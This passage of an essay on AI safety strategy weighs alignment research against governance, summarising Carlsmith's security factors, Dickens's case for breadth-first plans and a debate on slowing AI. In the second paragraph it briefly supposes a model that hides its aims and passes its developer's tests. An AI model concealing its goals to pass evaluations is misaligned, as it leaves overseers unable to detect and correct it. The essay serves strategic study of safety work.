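If either alignment or governance would be enough for a good outcome, but governance succeeds only when alignment does, then adding governance work leaves the chance of a good outcome at 30%, the same as for alignment alone. In that case, the best effort to add is one that succeeds when the other fails. If a good outcome requires both, that is the worst kind to add, because the two need to succeed together.

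Alignment and governance could easily fail together. Very short timelines hurt both, and a company that denies its safety team computing power may also fight regulation. But visible alignment failures could frighten governments into acting, which would make governance most likely to succeed when alignment research is going badly. Hidden failures would not have this effect, because a model that concealed its aims could pass the company's tests and leave politicians with nothing to react to.

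Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives a fuller account of how the fields fit together. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He distinguishes three "security factors":

- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop each new level of AI capability safely.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous that development is.
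- **Capability restraint** is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

Alignment research mostly supplies safety progress, and governance mostly supplies restraint. Risk evaluation needs both, because it depends on good tests and on laws or agreements that give testers access.

Carlsmith argues for restraint because safety progress takes time, even when AI systems do most of the work. If developers do not have enough time at one stage to make the next stage safe, they will fail. He says that people who oppose restraint but admit that such situations are realistic are in effect saying that in those situations "our plan is to die". He especially wants to create the option to slow down if the evidence gets worse, which he calls "building the brakes". On this view, a good outcome requires both technical alignment and governance in some futures but not in others,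 and good risk evaluation would show which kind of future we are in.

Carlsmith also acknowledges the difficulties. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can stop people from developing new ideas. As algorithms improve, any computing power that evades an agreement can do more, so the agreement may protect people less each year. Halting progress ("red-lighting") is easier to design than a system that also approves further steps once they are safe ("green-lighting"). International approval might require countries to share their algorithms with one another. He is less pessimistic about domestic regulation, but still fairly pessimistic, and he worries that international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage.

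In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Michael Dickens calls a plan "depth-first" if each step depends on the one before. His example is Google's safety plan of April 2025, which he considered the best of any frontier company's. He lists eight conditions that must all hold for the plan to work, including fairly predictable progress, tests that can reveal dangerous abilities, and Google later devoting enough computing power to alignment instead of something more profitable.

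A breadth-first plan combines actions that depend on different conditions, so that one can work when the others fail. Google's plan has some breadth because it includes measures to stop a model from pursuing misaligned goals and measures to limit the harm if those fail. Dickens wants much more breadth. He thinks the broadest published plan is by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who consider four possible futures and prefer one in which countries build the ability to halt AI development and then use it. He says that route depends on the fewest conditions.

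A plan that depends on fewer conditions is not necessarily more likely to succeed. Agreement between rival governments is one condition, but it may be harder to meet than all eight of Google's conditions together. Dickens accepts in a footnote that the joint probability is what matters.

The parts of a broad plan also must not interfere with one another. A commenter on Dickens's essay liked the idea of publishing many stories about well-behaved AI for models to learn from, because it is cheap, nobody would object and it wouldn't interfere with anything else. Anthropic's experiments with such stories suggest that they help. By contrast, Alexander opposes asking alignment staff to quit in order to raise awareness, because that would weaken one bet to improve the odds of another.

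### An exchange that ended in agreement

In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), Seth Herd and the pseudonymous cousin_it debated the choice directly. They exchanged statements in private and revised them in response to each other before publishing. They started on different sides and report that they convinced each other on many points and that their positions "converged a lot".

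Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026) is a satirical summary written by an AI, so its details deserve caution. According to Barlark, one side argued that activism to slow AI down is undervalued and that some money should move to it at the margin, noting that Ralph Nader made cars safer without working on car technology. The other replied that the answer depends on the project, and supplied a spreadsheet for readers to enter their own estimates. Barlark also reports a suggestion that ideally fewer than 5% of companies' alignment staff would quit loudly, along with a larger number of people who work on capabilities. Both sides concluded that people should work on alignment, on slowing AI down, and on better models for choosing between them.

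Agreement between two people who set out to persuade each other is weak evidence about the odds in either field. Answering "both" also doesn't help anyone decide where the next person or the next million dollars should go. The reply about particular projects is more useful, because projects within each field probably differ more than the two fields do on average.

Barlark says the second author's top priority was to find out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems. That research could change where extra effort should go, for example if it lowered alignment's chance of success from 30% to 5% while governance stayed at 10%. If either success were enough, the better target would change from alignment to governance, because an extra percentage point for governance would raise the overall chance of success by 0.95 points, compared with 0.9 for alignment. If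 both were needed, the better target would change from governance to alignment, because an extra point for alignment would add 0.1 points, compared with 0.05 for governance.
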